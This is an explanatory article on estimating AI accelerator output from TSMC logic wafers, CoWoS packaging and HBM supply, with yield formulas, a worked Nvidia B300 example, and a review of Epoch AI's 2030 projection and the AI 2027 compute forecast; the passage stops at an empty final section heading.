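# Projecting AI accelerator production from foundry, packaging and memory capacity plans

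## How factory capacity is turned into a number of accelerators

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The companies that design these chips outsource their manufacture and buy three scarce inputs from other firms. Leading-edge logic wafers, which are 300 mm discs of silicon, carry the computing circuits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the data they process. Advanced packaging joins the two in one package, and most accelerators use a process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI hardware, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the logic wafers and essentially controls CoWoS. The memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron.

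Because there are so few suppliers, a forecaster can estimate from their expansion plans how many accelerators the world will be able to build in a given year. The arithmetic is short, but any of several mistakes can change the estimate by 30% or more. Most of these mistakes involve misunderstanding what a "capacity" figure counts.

### From wafer to tested package

The first step is fabrication. TSMC makes accelerator dies, the individual chips on a wafer, with its most advanced processes, the N5, N3 and N2 families (N5 includes the process that TSMC sells as 4 nm). A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern one field at a time, and the maximum field size, called the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Accelerator designers make dies close to this limit. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the die size of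 Nvidia's H100 as 814 mm². Designers who want more silicon than the limit allows put two or more dies in one package.

Testers then probe the dies before a saw cuts the wafer apart, a step called dicing. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and dicing together. Only dies that pass the tests go on to packaging.

Meanwhile, a memory maker builds the HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on a base die that acts as a controller. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the dies. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) lists 8 to 12 DRAM dies per stack for the HBM3 generation and 16 for HBM4. A taller stack holds more data but has more joints that can fail. If each layer bonded successfully 99% of the time (an illustrative figure), 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks would survive.

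TSMC then assembles the parts using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer that connects them, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that links the package to the circuit board. The interposer is necessary because each HBM stack has a 1,024-bit connection, sixteen times as wide as a standard memory module's, and as Patel and colleagues explain, neither a circuit board nor a substrate can carry wires that dense. Many interposers fit on one 300 mm wafer, so the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers too, and these are easily confused with logic wafers.

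CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer, while CoWoS-L, which suits bigger packages, embeds small silicon bridges in a layer of other material. TechInsights took apart an Nvidia B200 and found two dies of nearly reticle size and eight SK hynix memory stacks, joined with CoWoS-L (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and final test take about eight weeks.

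### The smallest of three quantities

An accelerator needs all three inputs, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

> **accelerators built = min (what logic allows, what packaging allows, what memory allows)**

Written out, the three numbers are:

> **logic allows** = logic wafers × share for accelerators × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ logic dies per package × packaging yield
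>
> **packaging allows** = packaging wafers × share for accelerators × packages per wafer × packaging yield
>
> **memory allows** = gigabytes of HBM × share for accelerators ÷ gigabytes per accelerator × packaging yield

Wafers and gigabytes are annual totals. Yield is the fraction of dies, stacks or packages that pass testing. The binding input is the one that allows the fewest accelerators.

The share of capacity that goes to accelerators, or allocation, has much more room to grow for logic than for memory or packaging. Nearly all HBM and most CoWoS capacity already goes to accelerators, so there is little left to reassign. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use the same logic processes as accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers took only about a tenth of advanced logic output in 2025. Raising that share from 10% to 20% would double the number of accelerators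 that logic capacity allows without any new factories, provided that TSMC's other customers gave up the capacity.

The memory line starts from finished, tested stacks. A forecaster who starts from DRAM wafers instead must calculate "gigabytes of HBM" as DRAM wafers assigned to HBM × dies per wafer × die yield × gigabytes per die × stacking yield. Each line also covers only one accelerator model, so when several models share the same factories, the forecaster must either divide the inputs among them or assume an average accelerator.

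Epoch AI does the same calculation in reverse. It divides the number of accelerators sold by dies per wafer and by the yields to find how many wafers those accelerators required. It measures memory in dollars instead of gigabytes because published estimates of the HBM market are in dollars.

Packaging yield appears in all three lines because a failed package takes its contents with it. In its cost breakdown of the B200, Epoch AI treats the logic dies and HBM stacks in a package that fails testing as unrecoverable. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model for chips made of several dies, write the loss as a formula. Let *b* be the chance that one die bonds properly to the interposer, *n* the number of dies and stacks in the package, and *s* the chance that the interposer bonds properly to the substrate. The maker then has to start with

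> 1 ÷ (*bⁿ* × *s*)

sets of good parts for every good package. With two logic dies and eight memory stacks, *n* is 10. If every bond succeeded 99% of the time, 90% of packages would survive, and for each 100 good ones the maker would scrap about 11 others, along with 22 working logic dies and 88 working stacks. The interposer's own defects do not enter this part of the formula. Feng and Ma assume that the maker finishes the interposer first and can discard a bad one before mounting anything on it.

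Bonding dies successfully 99% of the time is harder than it sounds, because each bond consists of thousands of tiny connections. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of very large chips, cites research in which more than 99.99% of individual connections worked, yet only 81.46% of dies with over 2,000 connections bonded without a fault. Testing dies before assembly reduces waste but can't eliminate it, because some defective dies pass the test and go into packages anyway. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes a term for these dies.

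For a single product, packaging yield equally scales the accelerator counts that foundry, packaging and memory capacity would each allow, so it changes how many accelerators are produced but not which input limits production.

### Good dies per wafer

Dies are rectangles and wafers are circles, so some of the silicon at the edge goes to waste. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a standard approximation for a wafer of diameter *D* and a die of area *A*:

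> dies per wafer = π(*D*/2)² ÷ *A* − π*D* ÷ √(2*A*), rounded down

The first part divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second part, the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die, subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For an 800 mm² die, the calculation is 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. Epoch AI also leaves out a 3 mm rim that the factory cannot use, which lowers the count to 61.

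Defects then remove some of these. Du and colleagues, like Feng and Ma, use the negative binomial yield model:

> yield = 1 ÷ (1 + *dA*/α)^α

Here *d* is the number of defects per square centimetre, *A* is the die area in square centimetres, and α describes how much the defects cluster, with a smaller α meaning stronger clustering. Clustered defects ruin fewer dies, because several land on a die that one alone would have ruined.

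Large dies have lower yields because a die with eight times the area has, on average, eight times as many defects, and one defect in the wrong place can ruin the whole die. The table applies both formulas with illustrative values of 0.07 defects per cm² and α = 3.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 640 | 93% | 597 | 59,700 mm² |
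| 200 mm² | 306 | 87% | 266 | 53,200 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 77% | 109 | 43,600 mm² |
| 800 mm² | 64 | 60% | 38 | 30,400 mm² |

Doubling die area from 400 to 800 mm² cuts the number of good dies per wafer by almost two thirds. Feng and Ma estimated that at 5 nm, defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² die.

Two published estimates offer a check on the 60% yield. *Wafer-scale Computing* estimates about 60% for a smaller die, 510 mm², on TSMC's older 7 nm process at 0.09 defects per cm². The formula with α = 3 gives 65% for those inputs, which is close enough. For the roughly 800 mm² dies in Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI uses a range of 40% to 70%, with 60% as the most likely value. The true figure is not public. The formula counts every die with a defect as lost, but designers can rescue some by switching off the faulty part, so the yield of saleable dies can be higher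 than the formula predicts.

### A worked example: the Nvidia B300

The B300, which Nvidia also calls Blackwell Ultra, is a convenient example because its main specifications are public. Nvidia describes two reticle-sized dies made on TSMC's 4NP process, part of the N5 family, and 288 GB of HBM3E in eight stacks of twelve layers. One package holds 106 dies, 2 for logic and 104 for memory, including the base die under each stack.

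Nobody outside the supply chain knows the remaining inputs exactly. The B300 has the same process and transistor count as the B200, so Epoch AI's die area and yield for the B200 are reasonable estimates for it. Two dies of 26 by 31 mm placed end to end, with a column of four memory stacks on either side (Epoch AI puts each stack at 11 by 11 mm), cover about 52 by 53 mm. With gaps, the interposer is roughly 54 mm square. Sixteen such squares fit on a 300 mm wafer in rows of three, five, five and three. The dies-per-wafer formula would give only 11 because its edge correction is too crude for pieces this large. Epoch AI also works from the layout of the package. The example assumes a packaging yield of 90%, towards the upper end of the 65% to 95% that Epoch AI allowed for the B200.

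| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per package | 2 | published specification |
| HBM per package | 288 GB | published specification |
| Dies per logic wafer | 64 | formula, for 800 mm² |
| Die yield | 60% | outside estimate for the B200 |
| Packages per packaging wafer | 16 | illustrative layout |
| Packaging yield | 90% | illustrative |
| Logic wafers for the B300 in a year | 200,000 | illustrative |
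| Packaging wafers for the B300 in a year | 220,000 | illustrative |
| HBM for the B300 in a year | 900 million GB | illustrative |

The three annual quantities are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real year. They are the amounts left after allocation, so the share in each line is 100%.

A logic wafer yields 64 × 60% ≈ 38 good dies, enough for 19 packages. 90% of these pass the final test, so each logic wafer gives 17.1 accelerators, and 200,000 wafers allow 3.42 million. A packaging wafer gives 16 × 90% = 14.4 accelerators, so 220,000 packaging wafers allow 3.17 million. The memory supply of 900 million GB, at 288 GB per package, fills 3.125 million packages, of which 2.81 million pass the final test. Memory is the limiting input, so the year's output is 2.81 million B300s.

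The next table changes one input at a time. Quantities are in millions of accelerators.

| Case | Logic allows | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Built | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.42 | 3.17 | 2.81 | 2.81 | memory |
| HBM supply 20% higher | 3.42 | 3.17 | 3.38 | 3.17 | packaging |
| 192 GB per package | 3.42 | 3.17 | 4.22 | 3.17 | packaging |
| Die yield 40% | 2.25 | 3.17 | 2.81 | 2.25 | logic |
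| Packaging yield 70% | 2.66 | 2.46 | 2.19 | 2.19 | memory |

With 20% more memory, accelerator output rises by only 13%, because packaging capacity runs out next. Another input usually becomes the limit when one bottleneck eases, which is a reason to distrust any forecast based on a single input.

The 192 GB row matches a real product, the B200, which has the same two dies and eight stacks. According to SemiAnalysis, memory rose to 288 GB because the stacks went from 8 layers to 12. That design change is enough to move the bottleneck from packaging to memory, with no change at any factory.

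In the starting case, about 35,000 logic wafers have no matching memory at the end of the year, but they can be stored for later use. Patel and colleagues describe how TSMC keeps nearly finished wafers in a "die bank" until the customer can package them. They report that Nvidia used one in 2023, when it ordered H100 wafers well before it had the packaging capacity to use them.

### From announced capacity to yearly output

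The formula uses wafers per year, but companies and analysts more often publish a monthly rate for the end of a year. Multiplying that rate by twelve overstates output whenever capacity is growing. For CoWoS, Epoch AI collected estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Twelve times the middle of the later range is 840,000 wafers, but TSMC's lines reached that rate only in December. If capacity grew steadily between the two year-ends, it averaged about 54,000 wafers a month, or 645,000 for the year, so multiplying the year-end rate by twelve gives a total that is 30% too high.

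Even 645,000 wafers is too high an estimate of the supply behind accelerators sold in 2025. An accelerator sold in January was packaged in November, and its logic wafer was finished earlier still. While capacity is rising, each year's sales therefore depend on the lower capacity of some weeks before. Epoch AI accounts for this by moving its packaging window back about eight weeks, which reduces the supply behind 2025 sales to between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers.

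Each input needs its own time window, because TSMC makes the logic dies well before it packages them. This lag is longer when measured from the day a wafer enters the factory than from the day it comes out, and die banks (stocks of finished dies awaiting packaging) can add months. A model that takes all three inputs from the same calendar year will have a small error in a stable market and a large one in a market that doubles every year.

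A factory may process less than its nameplate capacity, the amount it could process with every line full. Some announced capacity is only floor space. When TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan in 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that its cleanrooms could hold equipment for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging processes, but TSMC was far from having installed that equipment. Installed lines can also stand idle. In the same report, Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC was using less than 70% of its N5 capacity at the time, because demand for phones and PCs was weak.

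Capacity can also be of the wrong kind. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight. A single total for CoWoS doesn't show this mismatch. Epoch AI could trace 84% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to the four largest designers. The remaining 16% is some mixture of use by smaller customers, idle lines and errors in the estimate, and nobody outside TSMC can say in what proportions.

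Forecasters can adjust nameplate capacity by multiplying it by a utilisation rate, though the rate is usually a guess. At 90% utilisation, the 220,000 packaging wafers in the B300 example become 198,000, enough for 2.85 million accelerators instead of 3.17 million. That is only slightly more than the memory supply allows, so a small error in the rate could change which input a forecaster identifies as the bottleneck.

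### Packages, dies, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Forecasts state their results in four different units, and the same output looks very different in each. Here is the starting case of the example again:

| Unit | The same year's output | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2.81 million | – |
| Logic dies | 5.63 million | 2 per package |
| H100-equivalents | 7.0 million | 2.5 per package, from 8-bit computing speed |
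| Gigawatts | 5.6 | 2 kW per package, illustrative |

Packages are the natural unit for the supply chain, so from here on one package counts as one accelerator unless the text says otherwise. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to count each GPU die as a GPU, starting with its Rubin generation, which would have doubled the number of "GPUs" in a two-die package. By 2026 the Rubin rack was called VR NVL72, as in SemiAnalysis's coverage, where 72 is the number of packages. In forecasts made between those reports, "GPU" can mean either a die or a package.

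An H100-equivalent measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100. The conversion depends on which number format the forecaster uses. Nvidia lists the B300 at 5 petaFLOPS (5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) for 8-bit numbers and the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at 2, so one B300 equals 2.5 H100s. Nvidia also advertises a 7.5-fold gain over the H100, but that figure compares the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, a format Hopper lacks, with Hopper's speed on 8-bit numbers. Using it would raise the table's 7.0 million H100-equivalents to 21 million. The B300's memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running models, is only 2.4 times the H100's.

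The headline speeds on Nvidia's specification sheets often assume "sparsity", a technique that skips half of the numbers in a calculation. SemiAnalysis says no one uses it. The H100's headline speed for 16-bit arithmetic is 1,979 teraFLOPS, but its dense speed, meaning without sparsity, is 989. Dividing a new chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed therefore gives a ratio twice as high as it should be.

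Production expressed in gigawatts can be compared with the capacity of data centres and power stations. Nvidia lists a maximum power of 1,400 W for the B300, so one gigawatt could run about 714,000 of them if it powered nothing else. Processors, networking and cooling also need power, so the table uses a total of 2 kW per package, which gives 500,000 packages per gigawatt. The chip's power also depends on the server. SemiAnalysis lists 1.4 kW in Nvidia's GB300 systems and 1.2 kW in its HGX servers.

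Power per package also rises from one generation to the next, so a gigawatt runs fewer packages, though their combined computing power grows. An H100 draws up to 700 W. Counting chip power alone, a gigawatt can run 1.43 million H100s or 714,000 B300s, and those B300s have the 8-bit throughput of 1.79 million H100s. A forecaster who converts gigawatts into packages, or packages into H100-equivalents, therefore has to decide which chips the factories will be making that year.

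## Epoch AI's 2024 projection to 2030

The computation used in the largest AI training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in August 2024. The report examined whether electricity, chip manufacturing, training data or communication delays would stop that growth before 2030. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a run). Sixteen million H100s could do that in six months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed.

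In the projection, chip manufacturing was the second-tightest of the four limits, after electricity. Production data for 2024 and 2025 are now available to check the chip forecast, and some of its inputs have proved much more accurate than others.

### Wafers and growth rates

TSMC reports revenue for each process but not wafer counts, so Epoch AI divided the revenue by estimated wafer prices. This gave about 50,000 N3 wafers and 130,000 N5 wafers a month at the end of 2023, or 2.2 million a year. To allow for error, the model accepts anything from 100,000 to 330,000 a month. (This and the other ranges in the forecast are 80% confidence intervals.)

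Epoch AI drew on TSMC's history to choose a growth rate of 5% to 20% a year for leading-edge wafers. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's total wafer capacity grew 8% a year while its capital spending grew 15% a year. At the same ratio, 50% annual growth in spending would give 27% annual growth in capacity. The 8% figure is a weak guide to leading-edge growth because it covers everything TSMC makes, including old processes that hardly expand.

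These inputs give a total of 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030. Compounding the two low ends over six years gives 8 million, and compounding the two high ends gives 39 million. The published range is a little narrower because the model samples its inputs at random and seldom combines two extremes. Epoch AI expected about 20% of the wafers, or 2 to 7.4 million, to go to data-centre GPUs. Using its estimate at the time of 28 good H100 dies per wafer, those wafers would yield 56 to 207 million dies.

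Epoch AI assumed that GPU production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and memory. TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to between 33,000 and 35,000 in December 2024, and had announced that capacity would grow 60% a year through 2026. SK hynix expected demand for HBM memory to grow 60% a year, probably measured in revenue, while one analyst firm expected HBM production volume to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028.

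According to an appendix, the model grows GPU output at the 30% to 100% rate and uses the wafer projection only as a ceiling. With the chosen inputs, that ceiling has no significant effect by 2030, so the 10 to 37 million wafers, the most concrete numbers in the forecast, hardly influence its result. The result depends on packaging and memory, but only through a single shared growth rate. Epoch AI did not separately work out how many packages fit on a packaging wafer or how many gigabytes each accelerator would need, so the model can't show whether packaging or memory would run out first.

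### From 50% more revenue to 35% more GPUs

TSMC had forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year for five years. Epoch AI took this as growth in revenue, some of which would come from higher prices. TSMC's operating margin had been rising about five percentage points a year, and investors expected price increases to keep it rising. After adjusting for higher prices, Epoch AI estimated that GPU volume would grow about 35% a year.

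The formula in the accompanying note doesn't produce that number. It subtracts the yearly rise in margin from the growth in revenue, and 50% minus 5 points is 45%. But the 35% is defensible if one works from prices. Suppose the cost of making each unit stays constant and the margin starts at 42%, about where TSMC's stood in 2023. Cost is then 58% of the price. For the margin to reach 47%, cost has to fall to 53% of the price, so the price must rise by a factor of 0.58 ÷ 0.53, or 9.4%. Volume growth is then

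> 1.50 ÷ 1.094 = 1.37, or 37%

in the first year. If the margin keeps rising five points a year for five years, volume growth averages 34%.

Over six years, 35% annual growth multiplies output by 6, and 45% growth multiplies it by 9. Epoch AI treated 35% as a cautious figure and compared it with a forecast from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, of 70% annual growth for data-centre chips through 2027, which Epoch AI converted to about 60% in units. The final range of 30% to 100% includes both figures, with TSMC's near the bottom.

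### From the world's chips to one training run

Epoch AI's median projection is that a single well-supplied lab could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to one training run in 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. This figure is lower than projected world production because it comes after two deductions unrelated to manufacturing.

The first deduction is for competition between labs. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and that Google, the largest owner, had 0.4 to 1.4 million of them, or about a third. The second is for serving models to users. If a lab splits its computing power evenly between training and serving in 2029, and training then quadruples, in 2030 it uses four times as much for training as for serving the 2029 models, so training gets 80%. Multiplying a third by 80% leaves the lab about 26% of the world's chips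 for training, with a range of 16% to 40%.

Dividing the median by 26% gives the production forecast, a world total of about 385 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gave a range of 2 × 10³⁰ to 4 × 10³¹ FLOP a year for this total, or roughly 80 million to 1.6 billion H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. These figures count chips accumulated over several years of production.

A simplified version of the calculation comes close to the published results. The table starts from 1.75 million H100s in 2024, the midpoint of Epoch AI's expected range for that year, and improves each year's chips by 44%, as the model does.

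| Yearly growth in units | Units made in 2030 | H100-equivalents made, 2024–2030 | 26% share for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.4 million | 160 million | 42 million |
| 60% | 29 million | 460 million | 120 million |
| 100% | 112 million | 1,530 million | 400 million |

The published low of 20 million is below the first row because the model also varies the share that one lab can get. The 112 million GPUs in the last row would need 4 million wafers in 2030, at 28 dies per wafer. If leading-edge output grows 12% a year from 2.2 million, TSMC will make only 4.3 million wafers that year. The top of the range would use nearly all of them, far more than the 20% that Epoch AI expected GPUs to get. If GPU production grows 60% a year, it needs about a quarter of the wafers, which fits the assumption reasonably well.

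Both deductions now look too small. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, for research and serving as well as training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity, roughly a tenth of the 26% in the 2024 model. It also estimates that serving models takes 60% to 80% of computing power, compared with the 20% assumed a year earlier. The comparison with the 26% isn't entirely fair, because that figure describes what a lab could do if it wanted the largest possible run. Still, the 385 million is the figure to use for the 2024 forecast of chip supply, rather than the 100 million.

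### If every advanced wafer made GPUs

For an upper bound, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC would use all its capacity at 5 nm and below for GPUs from 2024 to 2030, leaving none for phone or PC processors. The largest possible training run would rise from 10²⁹–5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 10³⁰–2 × 10³¹ FLOP, an increase of four to ten times. Raising the GPU share from 20% to 100% would alone give a fivefold increase. The 10 to 37 million wafers in this scenario would yield 280 million to 1 billion working H100-sized dies.

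The case also assumes that packaging and memory keep up, which is its least realistic assumption. In the B300 example, one logic wafer supplies enough dies for 19 packages, but one packaging wafer holds only 16. Turning all of TSMC's leading-edge wafers from 2025 into B300s would have taken about 4 million packaging wafers, more than six times the CoWoS capacity available that year. The upper bound is useful as a measure of how much logic capacity AI could in principle take from other products, but it is not a realistic production scenario.

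### Wafer output grew faster than assumed

The projection's starting level of 2.2 million wafers a year matches Epoch AI's later estimate for TSMC in 2024. In its accounting of the components used in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates world output at 5 nm and below at about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Other foundries made about a tenth of each total, which leaves TSMC with 2.2 million and 3.4 million. TSMC's output rose 53% in a single year, far above the 5% to 20% that the projection assumed.

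Part of the 53% reflects a weak start to 2024. Growth between the fourth quarters of the two years was 30%, still well above the range.

Higher prices could account for some more of it. The later estimates divide TSMC's revenue by a fixed price per wafer, so they overstate the growth in wafers if TSMC charged more in 2025 than in 2024. A price rise of 9%, as in the margin calculation above, would lower that growth from 53% to about 40%. Prices would have had to rise 28% in a year to lower it to 20%. An error that large seems unlikely, because SemiAnalysis's count of N3 wafers for 2025, which Epoch AI uses as a check, is only 7% lower than Epoch AI's own.

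Utilisation probably explains more. The 5% to 20% range was based on growth in TSMC's capacity, while the later estimates measure wafers sold, which could grow faster than capacity because TSMC had idle lines. SemiAnalysis had put N5 utilisation below 70% in 2023. If it was 70% at the end of that year, the lines producing 130,000 N5 wafers a month could have made 186,000. Adding the 60,000 to 70,000 a month that the Taiwanese press reported for N3 gives a total capacity of about 250,000. In the last quarter of 2025 TSMC sold about 325,000 a month. If its lines were full by then, capacity had grown only 14% a year, which is within the assumed range. This result depends heavily on the 70% utilisation figure. If N5 utilisation had recovered to 85% by the end of 2023, capacity growth would be 22% a year, just above the range.

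So Epoch AI may have misjudged how many wafers TSMC would produce even though it was roughly right about how fast TSMC builds capacity. With its idle lines now in use, TSMC would need new factories or lines converted from other processes to keep growing at the pace of 2025.

The total through 2030 could still fall within the original range. TSMC made about 5.7 million leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025 combined. If output stays at its 2025 level, the total will reach 23 million by the end of 2030. If output grows 20% a year, the total will reach 36 million, almost exactly the top of the range.

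### Whether wafers were the main limit

In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would use about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's N5 output, and concluded that packaging and memory would limit production long before wafers did. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, more than the 1.5 to 2 million H100s expected. Even so, the conclusion was right for 2024 and 2025. The four largest accelerator designers took only 7% of leading-edge logic in 2024 and 10% in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that they took over 90% of packaging and HBM in 2025.

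Packaging and memory also expanded about as fast as the optimistic end of the forecast. CoWoS capacity grew by nearly 90% during 2025, based on the middle of the year-end estimates. The HBM market roughly doubled in value from 2024 to 2025, although higher prices per gigabyte may account for some of that increase.

Wafers were plentiful for accelerators because accelerators used so few of them. If GPU output keeps growing several times faster than wafer output, that will stop being true and the conclusion will fail before 2030. Epoch AI noted that Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's N3 production in 2023 and that Nvidia, with its high profit margins, might outbid Apple and Qualcomm in the same way, but it left this possibility out of its main forecast.

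By May 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025, because accelerator designers could outbid other customers for wafers, but forecasts a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to 3 nm. SemiAnalysis has modelled an outright shortage of 3 nm wafers.

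### Computing power and the 2025 report

The forecast was most accurate for total computing power. Unit growth of 30% to 100% a year, multiplied by a 44% yearly gain in performance, implies that the computing power of each year's chips should grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range. Signs that growth has slowed further during this period are not statistically significant.

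However, the growth came about somewhat differently from how Epoch AI modeled it. Epoch AI projected the number of dies of a fixed size and assumed that each new chip would be 44% faster per year. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has two dies where the H100 has one, so each die is only 25% faster after roughly three years. At 44% a year, each die would have been about three times as fast. Nvidia got most of its improvement by putting more silicon in each package, which uses up wafers and packaging area much faster than if each die had improved at the assumed rate. A forecaster who combines the growth in dies with the growth in speed per package therefore counts the second die twice.

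The 385 million H100-equivalents implied for 2030 are still achievable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative sales at more than 15 million through about the end of 2025. To reach 385 million, the stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year for five years, which is slower than it has been growing.

*AI in 2030*, which appeared a year later and covers the same horizon, mostly replaces the supply argument with a trend. Epoch AI projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will keep growing by a factor of 2.3 each year, through more chips and better ones. That rate would turn the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that the report gives for mid-2024 into about 550 million by mid-2030, somewhat above the 2024 projection's median and well inside its range. This agreement is weak evidence that factories can deliver the chips, because extending the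 trend already assumes that they will.

The 2025 report names chip production as a possible bottleneck, along with investment, data, power and latency, and judges that none of them is clearly an obstacle. But its hardware section does not estimate wafers, packaging or memory. It lists willingness to invest, breakthroughs in hardware, breakthroughs in training, and the use of training clusters to serve models instead as things that could change the growth of AI clusters, but does not list a shortage of components. The report therefore did not revise the 2024 wafer and growth assumptions, even though TSMC's output was by then growing at more than twice the highest rate in those assumptions.

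## The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027. To estimate how many chips the scenario's companies could have, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

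That is growth of about 2.25 times a year, the product of two rates. Dean expected each square millimetre of chip to become 1.35 times as fast every year and factories to make 1.65 times as much chip area. The 65% growth in area is near the middle of the 30% to 100% range for unit growth in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

### Chip area and performance density

Performance density is a chip's computing performance divided by its die area. Dean measures performance as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its performance is roughly 15,800. Dividing that by its die area of 814 mm² gives a density of 19.4.

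To get the year's output in H100-equivalents, Dean multiplies the chip area produced, counted in H100-sized chips, by the average density relative to the H100.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance density of the average chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.40 |
| Chip area produced (H100-sized chips) | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
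| Computing power produced (H100-equivalents) | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at year-end (H100-equivalents) | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

For 2025, 9 million × 1.22 gives 11 million. The stock includes about 2 million H100-equivalents made before 2023 and leaves out chips older than about four years.

Working from area avoids counting the second die of a Blackwell package twice. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon, so its performance per unit of area would be 2.5 times as high. Over three years, that is an improvement of 1.35 times a year, which matches the historical trend Epoch AI had found. Dean assumed that other designers' chips would improve at the same rate as Nvidia's because they depend on the same TSMC processes.

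Only the 2027 density depends on the scenario's assumptions about AI progress. The trend would put it at 2.2, but Dean raised it to 2.4 because AI companies in the scenario are automating the design of specialised chips by then. Without that adjustment, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Dean estimated that TSMC made 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million good H100-sized dies, and that accelerators used at most 3% of those wafers. Even if accelerator production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of 2023 capacity by 2027, not counting new factories. Wafers were therefore very unlikely to be the bottleneck.

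Accelerators would need less than that under the forecast's own figures. If combined N5 and N3 capacity grew 15% a year, as Dean expected, accelerators would use 7% of it in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 20% in 2027. The first two shares match those that Epoch AI later estimated for the four largest designers. However, the combined figures could hide a shortage of N3, which Rubin needs. Dean expected wafer supply to limit chip production only after 2027, when annual growth in production would slow from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25.

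Until then, packaging and HBM were the binding inputs. TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024 and planned to expand it 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan and double capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because new packaging designs would lower yields and force TSMC to change its production lines:

> 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67, which the forecast gives as 1.65

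The memory estimate follows the same steps. HBM production lines had also expanded 2.5 times in 2024, and SK hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6 times a year. Dean again assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2, this time because stacks were getting taller and harder to make.

Packaging and memory thus limit production equally, but only because Dean gave them the same growth rate. The forecast doesn't convert either one into a number of accelerators, so it never takes the smaller of the two numbers. The result also depends heavily on suppliers beating their plans. With growth of 1.6 times a year, the same deduction for difficulty would leave 1.33, and chip area in 2027 would equal 13 million H100-sized chips instead of 25 million. The optimism was justified at least for packaging, since CoWoS capacity grew by nearly 90% during 2025.

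### How the method can hide a memory shortage

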